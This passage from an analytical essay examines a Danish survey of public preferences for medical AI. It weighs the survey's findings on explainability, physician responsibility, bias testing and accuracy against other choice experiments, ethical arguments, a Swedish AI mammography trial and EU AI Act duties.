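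The two studies' results still differ on partial explanations. The Danish utilities predict an even split between systems like B and C, but the jurors preferred C by 31 to 5 for strokes. The exact percentages mean little for 36 people who had discussed the matter together for days, but the split was far from even. Jurors reasoned that an accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives and that doctors don't usually explain how they reached one. The witnesses included a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association, which may have made the harm from errors vivid. The Danes spent a few minutes on a general questionnaire that gave no error rates and named no disease in its choice tasks. It's quite possible that they would have given accuracy more weight after five days of the same evidence.

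Medicine may also differ from other fields in this respect. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose a system from the position of an organisation that would use it. The participants favoured high performance more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law.

None of these results contradicts the Danish finding on responsibility. When the jurors voted, they couldn't choose who would be responsible, and some asked who would answer for a fatal misdiagnosis. When Busch and colleagues asked patients to assume AI and doctors were equally accurate, 72.9% wanted them to diagnose together, with the physician making the final decision, and only 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone. That supports the Danish result if "responsible" means having the final say, though it doesn't show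 how much accuracy patients would give up to leave that say with a physician.

### Other choice experiments

Zhang and colleagues searched for discrete choice experiments on AI in health care up to March 2026 and found 27 studies, covering 30 combinations of disease and use. Effectiveness, their category for attributes such as accuracy, was most important in 17 of the 30 combinations. These 17 results come from only 13 studies, because one Australian survey supplied four and an American survey of radiologists supplied two. The review also mixes patients and the public with clinicians, who may want different things.

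The Danish ranking has less support when the comparison is limited to studies that included both effectiveness and explainability. The review's table of attributes lists ten such studies. Effectiveness came first in all but two of them, the Danish and Singapore surveys. Explainability came first only in a South African study that did not include effectiveness.

Other research gives some support to the Danish ranking. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had already used AI, who gave explainability 29.5% and accuracy 16.0%. But Zhang and colleagues' review describes a 2021 survey of 728 Germans about skin cancer apps, also led by Haggenmüller, in which effectiveness came first.

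Every study's ranking depends on its levels, so counting first places has the same weakness as the Danish percentages. Neither the 17 first places nor the fourth place in the Danish survey proves how much people care about accuracy in general.

Responsibility ranked first only in Denmark and Singapore, where the surveys used the same questionnaire. Most of the other studies did not include it. In the three that did, two on breast cancer screening in Australia and one among patients in China, effectiveness was more important than responsibility. Explainability was the least important attribute in the Chinese study. The Danish and Singaporean surveys both excluded AI that performs worse than a doctor, and both offered "the AI system is responsible" as the only alternative to a responsible doctor. Either choice could have helped responsibility rank first, and a survey that changed one at a time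 would show how much each contributed.

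## What the authors concluded for policy, and whether it follows

Ploug and colleagues want health care policy to favour AI systems that leave a physician responsible, can explain their decisions and have a record of testing for discrimination. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policymakers should take the public's preferences into account, alongside ethical, legal, professional and political concerns.
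2. The survey suggests that people will accept AI for diagnosis and treatment planning, in mild and severe illness, on four conditions. A physician is ultimately responsible, the decisions are as explainable as a physician's, someone has tested the system for discrimination, and it performs at least as well as physicians.
3. Policy should therefore give priority to systems of this kind.
4. Respondents gave some weight to every attribute, so hospitals should tell patients about all of them, and not only about the reasons for a decision.

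They also conclude, more modestly, that nobody can dismiss transparency rules on the grounds that the public cares only about performance. The survey supports this well, since explanation clearly influenced people's choices.

### Autonomy and democracy

Ploug and colleagues give two reasons for taking public preferences into account in policy. Respect for individual autonomy favours policies that let people protect and pursue their own interests, and decision makers in a representative democracy should represent the people's interests.

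These reasons can support different policies. About a fifth of respondents' predicted choices favour significantly better performance over a full explanation. A rule that hospitals may only use systems whose decisions can be explained would follow the majority's preference but take the choice away from everyone else. Respect for autonomy seems to support letting each patient decide, which is difficult if the hospital buys one system for everybody.

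People's interests can differ from the preferences they state in a survey. A patient has an interest in surviving cancer even if they thought little about error rates while answering a questionnaire that gave none. Representing the public's interests might therefore mean giving performance more weight than respondents did. Ploug and colleagues say that preferences shouldn't decide policy alone, which allows for this, but they don't say how much weight preferences should have.

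### Preferring a system and accepting it

The weights in a conjoint survey show which AI systems people prefer to others, but not which ones they would accept, because someone may prefer one system to another without wanting either.

The "None of these" option could have helped here. Analysts can estimate its utility as they do for the other levels, and the average respondent would accept any system with a higher total utility. Ploug and colleagues report neither this utility nor how often respondents chose the option.

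A system that just meets their four conditions has a total utility between 3.106 and 3.472, depending on what the hospital uses it for. If "None of these" had a utility of 3.8, the average respondent would reject that system, so the four conditions would not be enough. If "None of these" had a utility of −2, the average respondent would accept even System B from the earlier choice task, which was untested and itself responsible for the decision. Two of the four conditions would then be unnecessary.

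Kantar Gallup presumably recorded the "None of these" answers, and publishing them would help a good deal. They would be an imperfect measure, since some people pick that option to avoid a difficult choice.

Gerdes (2025) cites this survey, along with Holm and Ploug's rating survey, as evidence that "people demand explainable AI". Respondents did prefer explained systems, but the published results don't show that they would refuse unexplained ones.

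### What patients should be told

The argument for telling patients about every attribute starts from the finding that all six were at least somewhat important, but the method nearly guarantees this finding. An attribute gets zero weight only if the answers show no preference at all between its levels, and even random answers would rarely show exactly none. Severity's weight of 1.5% is therefore weak evidence that patients want to hear about it.

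People can also want a feature without wanting to be told about it. Airline passengers want mechanics to inspect the engines, but few want to read the inspection report. Similarly, a respondent who preferred a tested system might be happy for a regulator to check the tests. Respondents did use information about testing when they had it, but they were choosing between systems, which hospital patients rarely do.

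The list of what patients should be told also changes between the paper's discussion and its conclusion. The discussion includes performance, but in the conclusion Ploug and colleagues call for information about responsibility, the key factors behind a decision and bias testing. They give no reason for leaving performance out, although a patient deciding how far to trust a diagnosis would surely want to know how often the system is wrong.

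*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020), which the survey paper cites, offers a better argument for informing patients. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that a right to disagree is worth little without the information needed to support the disagreement. They list thirteen pieces of information in four groups.

| What a patient may contest | Information the patient needs | Closest attribute in the Danish survey |
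|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Types of data; their sources | None |
| Bias | Training data; who labelled them; tests for bias | Discrimination |
| Performance | Performance; the tests behind that figure; key inputs to the diagnosis; alternative diagnoses; what would lead to reconsideration | Performance and explanation |
| Division of labour | The AI's role; the professionals' role; who is responsible | Responsibility and type |

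Suppose a system rates a woman's risk of heart disease as low. She might discover that it used an old blood pressure reading, or that its developers trained it mostly on data from men. Either discovery would give her a good reason to ask for another assessment, even if she couldn't follow the system's calculations.

This argument relies on patients' rights to privacy and to protection from harm and discrimination, so it would still hold if most Danes had no interest in the information. It also requires telling patients less in a routine consultation than the survey paper does. Ploug and Holm expect that most patients will not want to contest anything, and they require hospitals to tell every patient only that a professional used AI advice. Developers and hospitals must be able to supply the rest of the information if a patient contests that advice.

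Ploug and Holm add that contestability does not reduce performance, because nobody has to retrace every step of the calculation. If they are right, the conflict that motivated the survey largely disappears in practice, since a hospital could use the best system available and still tell patients what they need to know. But contestability requires identifying the key inputs to a diagnosis, which for a deep learning model usually means relying on an approximation.

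### "As explainable as a physician's decision"

Ploug and colleagues concede that their survey provides little information about what kind of explanation people want. They defend the comparison with physicians as the simplest and most meaningful way to describe different levels of explainability. They argue that respondents would probably not expect every detail, because physicians also leave details out when consultations are short and patients can only take in so much.

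That is a reasonable defence of a survey question, but it is less helpful for writing a rule, because a hospital would have to know what meets the standard, and physicians give many kinds of explanation. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025), a lung cancer patient asks why they have the disease and is told that heavy smoking probably caused it. This is a good answer, though it leaves out the mutations in the lung cells. Another patient might ask how certain the diagnosis is, why it isn't the disease a neighbour had with the same symptoms, or whether the software's developer has a conflict of interest.

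Ploug and Holm argue that current explainability methods can't adequately answer many of these questions. They mostly show which parts of the input mattered. A heat map may highlight an area of an X-ray without showing which feature of that area was important. A doctor usually compares possible diseases and can explain why one fits better than another, while most AI systems classify a patient without explicitly making that comparison.

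Ploug and Holm also write that most of these explanations describe the system in general rather than the individual case. This is too sweeping, because LIME, one of the methods they discuss, was designed to explain single predictions. It fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for similar inputs, so their concern about simplification still applies, especially as the physician will often simplify the explanation again for the patient.

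The comparison with physicians may also set a lower standard than it seems to. In their 2020 paper, Ploug and Holm accept that health professionals are arguably black boxes too, since they can reconstruct the key factors behind a diagnosis but not their exact reasoning. "As explainable as a physician's" could therefore mean either a plausible account of the decision or an accurate one. The difference matters for large language models, which can write fluent reasons for a diagnosis much as a doctor would, but fluency doesn't show that those reasons produced the diagnosis. The survey included no question about whether people would settle for a plausible account.

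The survey also did not specify who should understand the explanation. Ploug and colleagues point out that patients can rely on their trust in professionals who understand the system, but if the professionals don't understand it either, everyone has to trust the system. Gerdes calls the second situation a kind of "double paternalism", in which the physician follows the AI and the patient follows the physician.

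### Accuracy and patients' lives

Some ethicists think favouring explainable systems is wrong if it makes diagnosis less accurate. If one system finds 90 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one finds 85, choosing the second means missing five more tumours in every 100. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks careful testing matters more than an explanation in such cases.

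Every system in the Danish survey at least matched a physician, but London's objection also covers improvements that patients miss out on. Even if two available systems are both better than a doctor, patients are worse off with the less accurate one.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate system only helps patients if clinicians use its output well. Experts in a field are especially likely to reject an algorithm's advice, and more so if the algorithm seems opaque. Suppose doctors ignore a tenth of the correct warnings from the opaque system, which finds 90 tumours, but only a fiftieth of those from the explainable system, which finds 85. The opaque system then leads to 81 diagnoses and the explainable one to about 83.

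These numbers are invented, and the reply depends on whether real clinicians behave this way. It also supports explanations for clinicians more directly than explanations for patients. It does not support every kind of explanation, because Hatherley and colleagues are sceptical of methods that explain an opaque system after the fact. Such methods only approximate the system's computations, which adds another source of uncertainty. Hatherley and colleagues argue only against always putting accuracy first, and do not want to ban opaque systems.

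They also question whether the trade-off between accuracy and explanation is real. They discuss the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that interpretable models can often match deep learning when the data consist of naturally meaningful features, as medical data often do. If that holds for a particular use, a hospital does not have to choose between the two, and should first check whether a good interpretable model exists.

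### AI with a physician in charge

The respondents' strongest preference, for a physician to be responsible, may be easier to reconcile with better performance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

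Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were somewhat rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

Keeping physicians in charge therefore need not mean giving up the benefits of AI. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists made the results better or worse. Gommers and colleagues also did not compare systems with more and less explanation, so the trial doesn't settle the dispute between London and Hatherley. At least one radiologist read every scan, but the software determined how many radiologists read each one, and some people who want a physician to be responsible might object to that.

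### Legal duties and standards based on risk

European law will require some of what Ploug and colleagues recommend. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems, treats most or all health care AI as high-risk, according to Ploug and Holm's 2025 paper. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the hospitals and professionals who operate them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty does not include explaining a diagnosis to the patient. The Act also requires human oversight, which FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists among the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

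The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The law firm Cooley puts medical devices in the later group.

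Data protection law already lets people contest decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. The arrangement respondents liked best may weaken this protection, because a decision that a physician really makes is not fully automated.

Toh and colleagues propose that Singapore vary its explainability standards with clinical risk. High-risk treatment decisions would need explanations that physicians can understand and pass on in plain language, while low-stakes screening tools would have more flexibility. They argue that demanding the fullest explanation everywhere would be expensive and would hold back useful systems.

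Their survey doesn't show that people want standards to vary in this way. It measured how much explainability mattered to people overall, and the published results don't show whether it mattered more for riskier decisions. Toh and colleagues cite the finding by Nussberger and colleagues that people rate interpretability as more important when the stakes are high, but put accuracy first in those cases if they have to choose. Strict explainability standards for high-risk decisions could therefore conflict with public preferences if they made those decisions less accurate.
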